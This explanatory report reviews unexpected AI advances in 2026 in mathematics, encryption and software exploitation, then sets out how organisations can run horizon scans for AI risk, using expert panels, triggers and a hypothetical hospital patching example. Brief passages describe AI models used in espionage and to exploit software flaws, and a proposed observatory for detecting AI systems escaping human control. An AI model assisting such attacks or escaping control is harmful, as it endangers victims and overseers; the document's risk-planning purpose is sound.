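Mathematicians were among the people most surprised by AI in 2026. New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026) describes a bet that the mathematician Daniel Litt made in March 2025. He thought AI had only a 25% chance of being able to write papers as good as the best mathematicians' by 2030, but a year later he expected to lose the bet.

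The Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 came sooner than most mathematicians expected. But as Quanta's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains, Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so it was unclear what the medals implied for research. An article in Scientific American, published by April 2026, still described AI as "nowhere near" solving major open problems. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, there has been news of AI in mathematics almost daily since then.

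On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counts 63% of the results as full solutions and most of the rest as solutions to special cases. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. One paper, which took far more than the standard procedure, proved part of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the spacing of prime numbers. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought such a result "complete science fiction" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the whole hypothesis.

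djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 people or AI systems had solved. In the last six months the total was 32, compared with a previous record of four in a year. It was also more than the total for 1992 to 2025.

AI Impacts' method measures a jump in years of progress at an earlier rate, minus the time that actually passed. At the earlier average of fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, the last six months brought more than 34 years of progress, so the jump is more than 33 years. At the record year's rate, 32 solutions are eight years of progress, so the jump is seven and a half years. Even the smaller figure is far larger than any jump on the hacking or general indexes.

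Some of this jump comes from the way we count. A proof, like an attack, is all or nothing, so a steady gain in reasoning can take a model from solving no famous problems to solving many. Effort also rose sharply, as nobody had paid for a serious attempt at 4,000 open problems at once before. The results don't fit the theory that AI had simply become good at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's results, and in djbinder's wider count of 300 problems, they made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human ones over the past decade.

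We can't say how much of the jump would remain after allowing for effort and counting, because nobody had a graded measure of progress on open problems. The public lists were only a rough guide. Quanta (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier.

Almost none of this was a threat when it appeared. In October, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's results, although he expected some once people understood the ideas.

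### Weaknesses in encryption

An attacker could use mathematical skill to break encryption, which protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

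The companies told the US government first and did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their switch to these standards to the first half of 2027. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

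We can't calculate the size of a jump in years of progress without knowing which algorithms are weak and how much easier they have become to break. But two companies found weaknesses separately at around the same time, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Their models had probably become good enough at the relevant mathematics.

### Which shifts could anyone have foreseen?

| Shift | Continuing the public trend | Developers' private data |
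|---|---|---|
| Longer software tasks, to May 2026 | Would have caught most of it, at the faster rate | Would have given the date |
| Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws | Would have been about seven months late | Would have given warning before the launch |
| Faster progress inside Anthropic | Gave signs from April, but no clear size | Needed for the size and likely cause |
| Open problems in mathematics | Missed it until May 2026 | Would have given some notice of the October release |
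| Weaknesses in encryption | No measure to continue | Gave notice only after the discovery |

Extrapolation would have predicted Mythos Preview better than the word "leap" suggests. Continuing Epoch's trend line would have put a model that good at exploiting flaws in about November 2026. The threat came in spring, but a planner with that forecast would have prepared for the right threat and could have started in time. However, Epoch published the index in June, and it includes tests that appeared only after the model's launch. In March, an outsider would have had to extrapolate from older tests, several of which were nearly saturated.

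Anthropic was in a better position because it had an early version of the model to test before April. From that version's scores, governments and software companies could have learned roughly when to expect the jump. Developers had this advantage to some degree in every shift in the table, since they see a new model's results before anyone else.

Private data has limits too. OpenAI must have known about its October results before it released them, and Anthropic knew about its proof of the Riemann hypothesis before the public did. But we know of no evidence that either company could have predicted a year earlier which problems its models would solve. A test score might have shown that the models' reasoning was improving quickly, but not whether they could soon prove a particular conjecture.

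The same is true of encryption. After October, it was reasonable to suspect that models that could settle famous questions in number theory might also find flaws in codes built on number theory. That suspicion would have been strategic warning, but it would not have specified an algorithm or a date. Even the companies did not know about the weaknesses until a model found them. An organisation that had already switched to the post-quantum standards because of concern about quantum computers was protected from these weaknesses without having forecast anything about AI.

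## How to design horizon scanning for AI risk

Some people conclude from cases like the early switch to post-quantum encryption that planners should spend less on predicting AI and more on coping with surprises. Others reply that nobody can prepare for everything, so someone still has to work out which threats will probably come first.

### Better forecasts or better preparation

Sarma and colleagues argue for better AI forecasting. They regard the field as immature, with few people independently checking the influential forecasting models and tests of AI quickly becoming less useful. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Many models have since scored in the high 80s, where the scores do little to show which is better. Sarma and colleagues want governments and other funders to pay for new tests that developers have not seen, and for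 indicators that analysts can follow almost in real time.

Langan Riekhof and Lin give more weight to preparation because they think nobody can eliminate surprise. They advise organisations to assemble a trusted team that can assess a surprise quickly, rehearse response plans, and decide in advance how they will communicate in a crisis. They also want leaders to appoint a devil's advocate who makes them prepare for events that seem unlikely.

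Preparation requires prediction because budgets are limited. A hospital could spend the same money on spare generators, faster software updates or extra checks on payments, and the best choice depends on what it expects to go wrong. Fast detection requires prediction too, because someone has to decide what to look for. But even an accurate forecast can be useless. Sarma and colleagues note that leaders have long underused forecasts, partly because a forecast seldom shows how a decision would change the outcome.

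The two sides recommend many of the same things. Langan Riekhof and Lin want continuous scanning of research papers, patents and trade. Sarma and colleagues want investments that would be useful in several different futures, such as government staff who can test AI systems. Both papers favour making plans before a crisis. They might still disagree about whether to spend additional money on better forecasts or better preparation. Preparation is often the safer choice, since even the best forecasters badly underestimated AI. But a fairly rough forecast can still be useful if it is only needed to decide which preparations come first.

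### Ask about one thing at a time

Organisers of a scan for AI misuse should ask separately whether a model can do something harmful, who can get access to it, whether anyone intends to misuse it, and how much harm would follow. Testers learn first what a model can do, AI companies decide who may use it, investigators see what criminals attempt, and hospitals or insurers see the damage. If organisers ask for a single severity score, readers can't tell which of the four made it rise.

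Splitting the questions takes more of the experts' time. In MIT's Delphi study, which covered 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues put cyberattacks, chemical weapons and autonomous weapons into one category. They acknowledge that this category ranges from national weapons programmes to lone criminals with ordinary software, but say a finer division would have asked too much of the panel. For each risk, an expert filled in ten percentages for severity and 28 ratings of who was vulnerable or responsible. An expert in five of the risks therefore faced 190 entries, plus any written reasons. A scan limited to one or two threats can split its questions without overloading its experts.

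Wide coverage also makes the totals hard to interpret. Experts in the MIT study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. According to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues warn against calculating a combined probability from these estimates, because the risks are probably linked and the study never asked for a combined figure. Treating the 18 risks as independent would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸ or more, which is at least about 85%. Organisers who want a combined probability should ask experts for it directly.

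Each question needs a date, a definite outcome and a named judge, such as a government agency whose published figures will settle it. Organisers should also test the questions on imaginary outcomes before they send the questionnaire. The MIT scale counted a loss of $100 million to $10 billion as severe and a loss above $100 billion as catastrophic, so a $50 billion loss fell into neither category. The gap appeared because pilot tests had led the team to raise the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, a sum that some risks already exceeded every year.

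Forecasts are also more useful when they are conditional on something a planner can watch or change. Saeri and colleagues asked how likely each catastrophe would be if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to prevent it. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate fell from 21% to 12%. But they kept the description short to avoid steering the experts, who may have imagined quite different policies, so a minister can't know exactly which policies would produce the nine-point reduction.

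Survey questions about AI risk are better when they specify a condition. For example, some biosecurity researchers asked about the risk of an epidemic if AI matched the best virologists on a particular test. One or two conditions per question are probably enough, because three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, and few people can give eight sensible probabilities for one event.

### How the panel should work

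The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a form of Delphi survey. Experts first research the questions and make private estimates. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, because considering the extremes first makes people less overconfident. A facilitator then shows everyone the group's answers and leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the questions mean. The experts then make a second private estimate, and the organisers average these without asking anyone to agree.

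The discussion matters because experts often interpret the same question differently without noticing. One may take "breaking into a network" to mean reaching a single machine, while another takes it to mean controlling all of them. Their estimates could then differ by tens of percentage points even if they agree about what AI can do.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef, including turtle strandings and the number of days the water would exceed 28°C. Of the 305 people invited, 76 took part, randomly divided into eight groups. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. The participants worked remotely, which kept costs down. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the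 protocol has also done well against prediction markets in early studies.

The reef has years of monitoring data, however, and AI has much less. Pooling estimates also can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as forecasters' underestimates of progress on mathematics tests. A panel on AI misuse therefore needs people who are likely to make different mistakes. Practitioners know how long a hospital takes to install a software fix, forecasters are used to putting numbers on uncertain events, and people who test models know what the latest ones can do.

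Testers may be the hardest to recruit. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) reports that it was particularly difficult to find people with a good grasp of new technologies for an annual scan of threats to wildlife. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) used the IDEA protocol to study how armed forces might use AI to enhance soldiers. Of its 33 participants, 26 came from the humanities and social sciences. This suited a study of ethics, but such a panel would be poorly placed to judge how fast AI's hacking skill is improving.

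Many of the best testers work for AI companies or depend on their money. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a maths test, and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only when the company announced a result on the test. Organisers can still use such people if they publish each person's conflicts of interest and don't let them form a majority.

Fame is a poor reason to choose participants. Hemming and colleagues cite research showing that experience and reputation often fail to predict who will estimate well, and that organisers can rarely identify the best individual in advance. A varied group of less famous people may therefore do as well as an eminent one, which helps when the budget is small.

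Hereth and colleagues also gave their panel a simple way to disagree. They assigned each shortlisted issue at least two "cynics", who researched it in depth before the workshop. Nobody served as a cynic for their own idea. A panel on AI could ask one cynic to argue that a threat will arrive much later than the average forecast, and another to argue that it will arrive much sooner.

Organisers should publish the range of answers as well as the average, which can hide a worried minority. Planners should find out what that minority knows before deciding anything. Sutherland and Ockendon switched from means to medians to reduce bias, which is sensible for ranking wildlife issues, but a median can hide such a minority altogether. Saeri and colleagues found the widest disagreement over the probability of catastrophe, so an average hides the most disagreement on the question with the highest stakes.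 Publishing reasons with the numbers takes editing time and may make some experts less frank, although anonymity helps.

### A baseline to beat and a record to check

Every capability forecast should start from a simple trend extrapolation. Panelists can depart from it, but they should explain why in writing, because the median forecast in the 2022 tournament did not beat trend extrapolation. If progress has recently sped up, the organisers should show both the long-run trend and the recent one. They will also need a test on which models still have room to improve. Where no such test exists, the baseline can be no change.

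A skill score then measures how much the panel improved on the baseline. It is 1 minus the ratio of the panel's average Brier score to the baseline's. A score of 0 means the panel did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse. Suppose the trend implies a 15% chance of an event, the panel says 40%, and the event happens. The baseline scores 0.7225 and the panel 0.36, so the skill score is 1 − 0.36/0.7225, or about 0.5. If the event doesn't happen, the baseline scores 0.0225 and the panel 0.16, so the skill score is about −6. Skill scores on single questions vary so much that organisers should average the Brier scores over several dozen questions before calculating skill.

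Few horizon scans have gone back to check their results. The best precedent comes from the conservation scan that Ockendon and the Cambridge ecologist William Sutherland help to run. Sutherland began it after President Bush and then the European Union promoted biofuels. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, and he thought they could have seen the policy coming if they had been looking. The first scan, in 2009, picked 15 little-known issues. The scan's annual budget is £9,000.

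In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) looked up what had become of the 15 issues. Five, including microplastic pollution and laboratory-grown meat, had become prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. An organisation that had prepared for all 15 would have prepared for 11 that had at least moderate effects.

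This is encouraging, but Sutherland was reviewing his own scan, and he and his colleagues judged success partly by coverage in scientific journals and the news, which the scan may have increased. The review also doesn't count important issues that the scan left out. It has no comparison group, and many issues that ecologists discussed in 2009 may have grown by 2019 whether or not the panel picked them.

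A horizon scan's rejected candidates could serve as a comparison for the ones it chose. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues (2026) started with 96 issues, discussed 35 and chose 15 for *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. In a few years, an outsider could check whether those 15 had grown more than the 81 the panel dropped. A scan for AI risk could make the same check possible with almost no extra work by keeping its full list of candidates.

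Ten years would be too long to wait for a verdict on AI, and even ordinary academic publishing delays can make a scan out of date. Hereth and colleagues held their workshop in June 2022 and published in December 2025. By then, almost three and a half of the five years in which they expected their most urgent issues to matter had passed, and ChatGPT had been out for three years.

### Updates and triggers

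Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if AI changes the economy in the late 2020s. The International AI Safety Report has already moved away from a purely annual schedule. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two short updates in between, one in October on new capabilities and one in November on safeguards and risk management. The updates took far less effort than a full report and gave officials fresher evidence. But they were progress reports rather than forecasts, so nobody can score them. The February edition was also already two months old when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

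A monthly panel gives fresher answers but takes a lot of work from its members. It would take less work to update every quarter and also within a week of events the organisers have listed beforehand. Without a list, people tend to react to whatever is in the news, as commentators did when they moved their predicted dates for human-level AI back and forth with each round of product releases. The list should include changes in well-known threats. According to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa*, scanning should cover issues on the verge of a large, rapid increase in intensity as well as obscure ones. AI-written fraud was a known issue of this kind in 2022, since specialists had described it four years earlier.

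Updated forecasts matter only if someone acts on them, so an organisation should decide beforehand what it will do and when. Twelve conservation bodies tested a way of doing this in *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review* (Sutherland, Allison and colleagues, 2012). Each body rated the possible impact of the 15 issues from the first scan on its own work as minor, moderate or substantial. It also placed each issue on a six-step scale of urgency, from ignoring it to responding immediately, and named triggers that would change its rating. Each body then saw the others' answers and could revise its own.

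For eight of the 15 issues, the comparison substantially increased how much action the bodies expected to take. The triggers for reconsidering an issue varied in quality. The Royal Society for the Protection of Birds said it would reconsider spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet if a government or company started doing it, which anyone could check. BirdLife International would reconsider several issues on "clear evidence of ecosystem-level effects", but scientists could disagree about whether that condition had been met.

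Microplastics show the risk of choosing a trigger for action that comes too late. Only about a quarter of the bodies' representatives had heard of the problem, and the typical rating was to track it without acting. The National Trust's trigger was a serious impact on the human food chain, real or perceived, and Fauna & Flora International's was evidence of harm to whole populations. By the time such evidence exists, the plastic is already in the sea. Fauna & Flora International later set up work on marine microplastics and credits the scans for it.

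Triggers for AI should therefore rest on signs that come before harm. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing security measures mainly on what models have been shown to do, and labour policy on observed effects such as job losses. This makes sense because a government can usually pay benefits after people lose their jobs, but it can't take back stolen medical records. Sarma and colleagues still want governments to build the systems for paying those benefits before the layoffs start.

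Agreeing on triggers doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Sutherland and colleagues warn that managers may not give money or staff to the issues they ranked highly. Two large global organisations declined to take part in their exercise because they thought it impractical to assess the issues against all their interests. A scan for AI risk will probably work best for an organisation with a narrow job, such as running hospitals or clearing payments.

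### False alarms, fatigue and secrecy

Suppose a scan checks 20 threats every quarter, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The organisation will have four false alarms a year on average. If it requires two independent signs before acting, the chance per check falls to 0.25%, or about one false alarm every five years. But if each sign appears for 80% of real threats, requiring both will catch only 64% of them. One sign should therefore be enough for a cheap precaution, while an expensive one should need two. Two news stories based on the same company announcement should count as one sign, because they are not independent.

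Panels also shrink. Hereth and colleagues began with 33 participants and had 20 at the workshop. The MIT study kept 79% of its experts through three rounds, partly by filling in their earlier answers so they only had to edit what they wanted to change. This saves time but may encourage people to leave old answers alone. Organizers of a scan could pay panel members, limit each update to a few questions, and replace some members every year. New members make it harder to compare answers over time, so a core group should stay.

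Publishing a scan can help attackers. If a hospital announces that it will install software fixes every week once AI becomes dangerous enough, it reveals that it doesn't do so now. The hospital can share the general questions and probabilities and keep its own weaknesses private. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar choice when they announced the weaknesses in encryption without naming the algorithms. But secrecy makes a scan harder to check, so an outside auditor should see the full version.

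The evidence a scan most needs is often private too. Sarma and colleagues say that companies own the most informative data on how far AI is speeding up AI research, and that no company wants to be the first to share it. They suggest common measurement standards and a trusted consortium that could hold the data. For a scan of hacking, the equivalent data would be early test results, which companies have before they release a model. A regulator could ask companies to report when an unreleased model passes an agreed score, without details that would help competitors or criminals.

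Outsiders can also collect evidence that is already public. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) propose an independent international body to monitor such evidence for signs of AI systems escaping human control. They interviewed 14 specialists and identified 12 kinds of traces, such as conversations with chatbots that users post online, entries in AI incident databases, and unexpected connections between computers. The Loss of Control Observatory has already documented hundreds of incidents from posted conversations.

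Some of these traces could also reveal misuse by people. The interviewees were suspicious of attacks that were far more thorough than necessary, or that used state-level techniques for a trivial purpose. An incident register could record such cases without proof that AI was involved. However, Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and nobody has validated their methods against a confirmed case. Monitoring will also get harder as people run more models on their own machines. For misuse, public traces are most useful for showing how often something already happens, which helps more with later scoring than with early warning.

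### A scan of AI-assisted exploitation, October 2025 to June 2026

A hospital group that started such a scan in October 2025 might have tracked the threat of attackers using AI to exploit flaws in its software. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. If that takes them 25 days and the hospitals install fixes after 30, each flaw leaves the group exposed for five days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure rises to 28 days. Installing fixes within seven days would bring it back to five.

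A panel of about a dozen practitioners, forecasters and model testers could have answered four questions, each with a deadline of 30 June 2026.

| Subject | Question | Who would know first |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will an independent tester report that an AI model took over a whole simulated company network without human help? | Government testers and AI developers |
| Access | Will a model with that ability be on general sale? | AI developers |
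| Intent | Will a developer or government agency report attackers using AI to exploit software flaws? | Developers, police and intelligence agencies |
| Harm | Will an AI-assisted break-in stop a hospital service for more than a day? | Hospitals and insurers |

The organisers would then have set a trigger for installing fixes weekly. Suppose the extra staff cost $150,000 a year, a serious break-in costs $20 million, and weekly fixes save nothing unless a model with that ability goes on sale. If one does, the panel puts the group's chance of a serious break-in over the following year at 6% with monthly fixes and 3% with weekly ones. Weekly fixes would then save, on average, 3% of $20 million, or $600,000. The change is worth making when the chance of such a model going on sale is above 150,000/600,000, or 25%. These figures are illustrative, but the hospital could have worked out its own in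 October, without knowing what would happen.

Without waiting for a trigger, the group could have listed every system connected to the internet and tested whether it could restore patient records from a backup. These precautions would have been worthwhile even if ordinary ransomware were the only threat.

If the trend in hacking tests since early 2025 had continued, a model as good at exploiting flaws as Claude Mythos Preview would have arrived in about November 2026, after the panel's deadline. A careful panel might still have started with a forecast of about 10% on the access question, to allow for faster progress.

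The first sign came in November 2025, when Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the work. The report would have nearly settled the question about intent, but it should have changed the capability forecast much less, because the hackers got into only a few of their targets.

On 10 December OpenAI reported that its models' score on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. It said it would plan as though each new model might reach the level it classed as "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI had published its definition of that level in April 2025, so the hospital group could have adopted it as a sign to watch. The definition included the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws. Solving a puzzle is easier than attacking a real network, but a score that nearly triples in three months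 is a good reason to call an extra meeting.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. A panel that had started at 10% could reasonably have raised its estimate past 25%, and the hospitals would then have begun installing fixes weekly. But a trigger worded to require proof of the ability would not have gone off, because OpenAI said that it lacked definitive proof and was acting as a precaution.

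In hindsight, it is easy to choose signs that lead to February. Expert panels have tended to raise their forecasts too slowly, and this one might have stayed at 15% or 20%. That forecast would have been much harder to justify after 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or after British government testers found that the model could take over a whole simulated network. That finding would have settled the capability question. Access was still restricted, but the panel would have known that the remaining obstacle was a company's decision and that competitors were not far behind.

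The scan would therefore have triggered weekly fixes in February if the panel was alert, or in April if it was slow. Anthropic had released the newer Fable 5 to the public by mid-June, so the hospitals would have had two to four months to change their routine. That is enough time to hire a contractor and rearrange night shifts, but probably not enough to replace old scanners and ward computers that can't take new software.

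### What the scan would still have missed

The panel would not have known the date or size of the April jump, because the early test results were private. Notifying a regulator could have given the hospitals some warning, but no rule required it.

The access question was also too crude. It would probably have covered just whether a model was on sale, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Reports of serious flaws then rose sharply, and each flaw that a company repairs can become another fix for a hospital to install. If this tripled the cost of the weekly schedule to $450,000, the trigger would rise from 25% to 75%. A plan drawn up in October would then have used the wrong cost, and the answers to the four questions would not have revealed the error.

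Weekly fixes also don't protect against a flaw that only the attacker knows about, because there is no fix to install. They don't help when the break-in happens at a supplier either. In the ShinyHunters case, a customer could have kept its own systems up to date and still lost its data. The attackers in Anthropic's cases also used models weaker than the Mythos class, so a panel watching the strongest models would have been watching the wrong ones.

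The hospital group could have reduced its losses in these cases by giving suppliers less data and by practising how to treat patients for a few days without the computer system. Neither step requires knowing which model the attackers will use or when they will use it.
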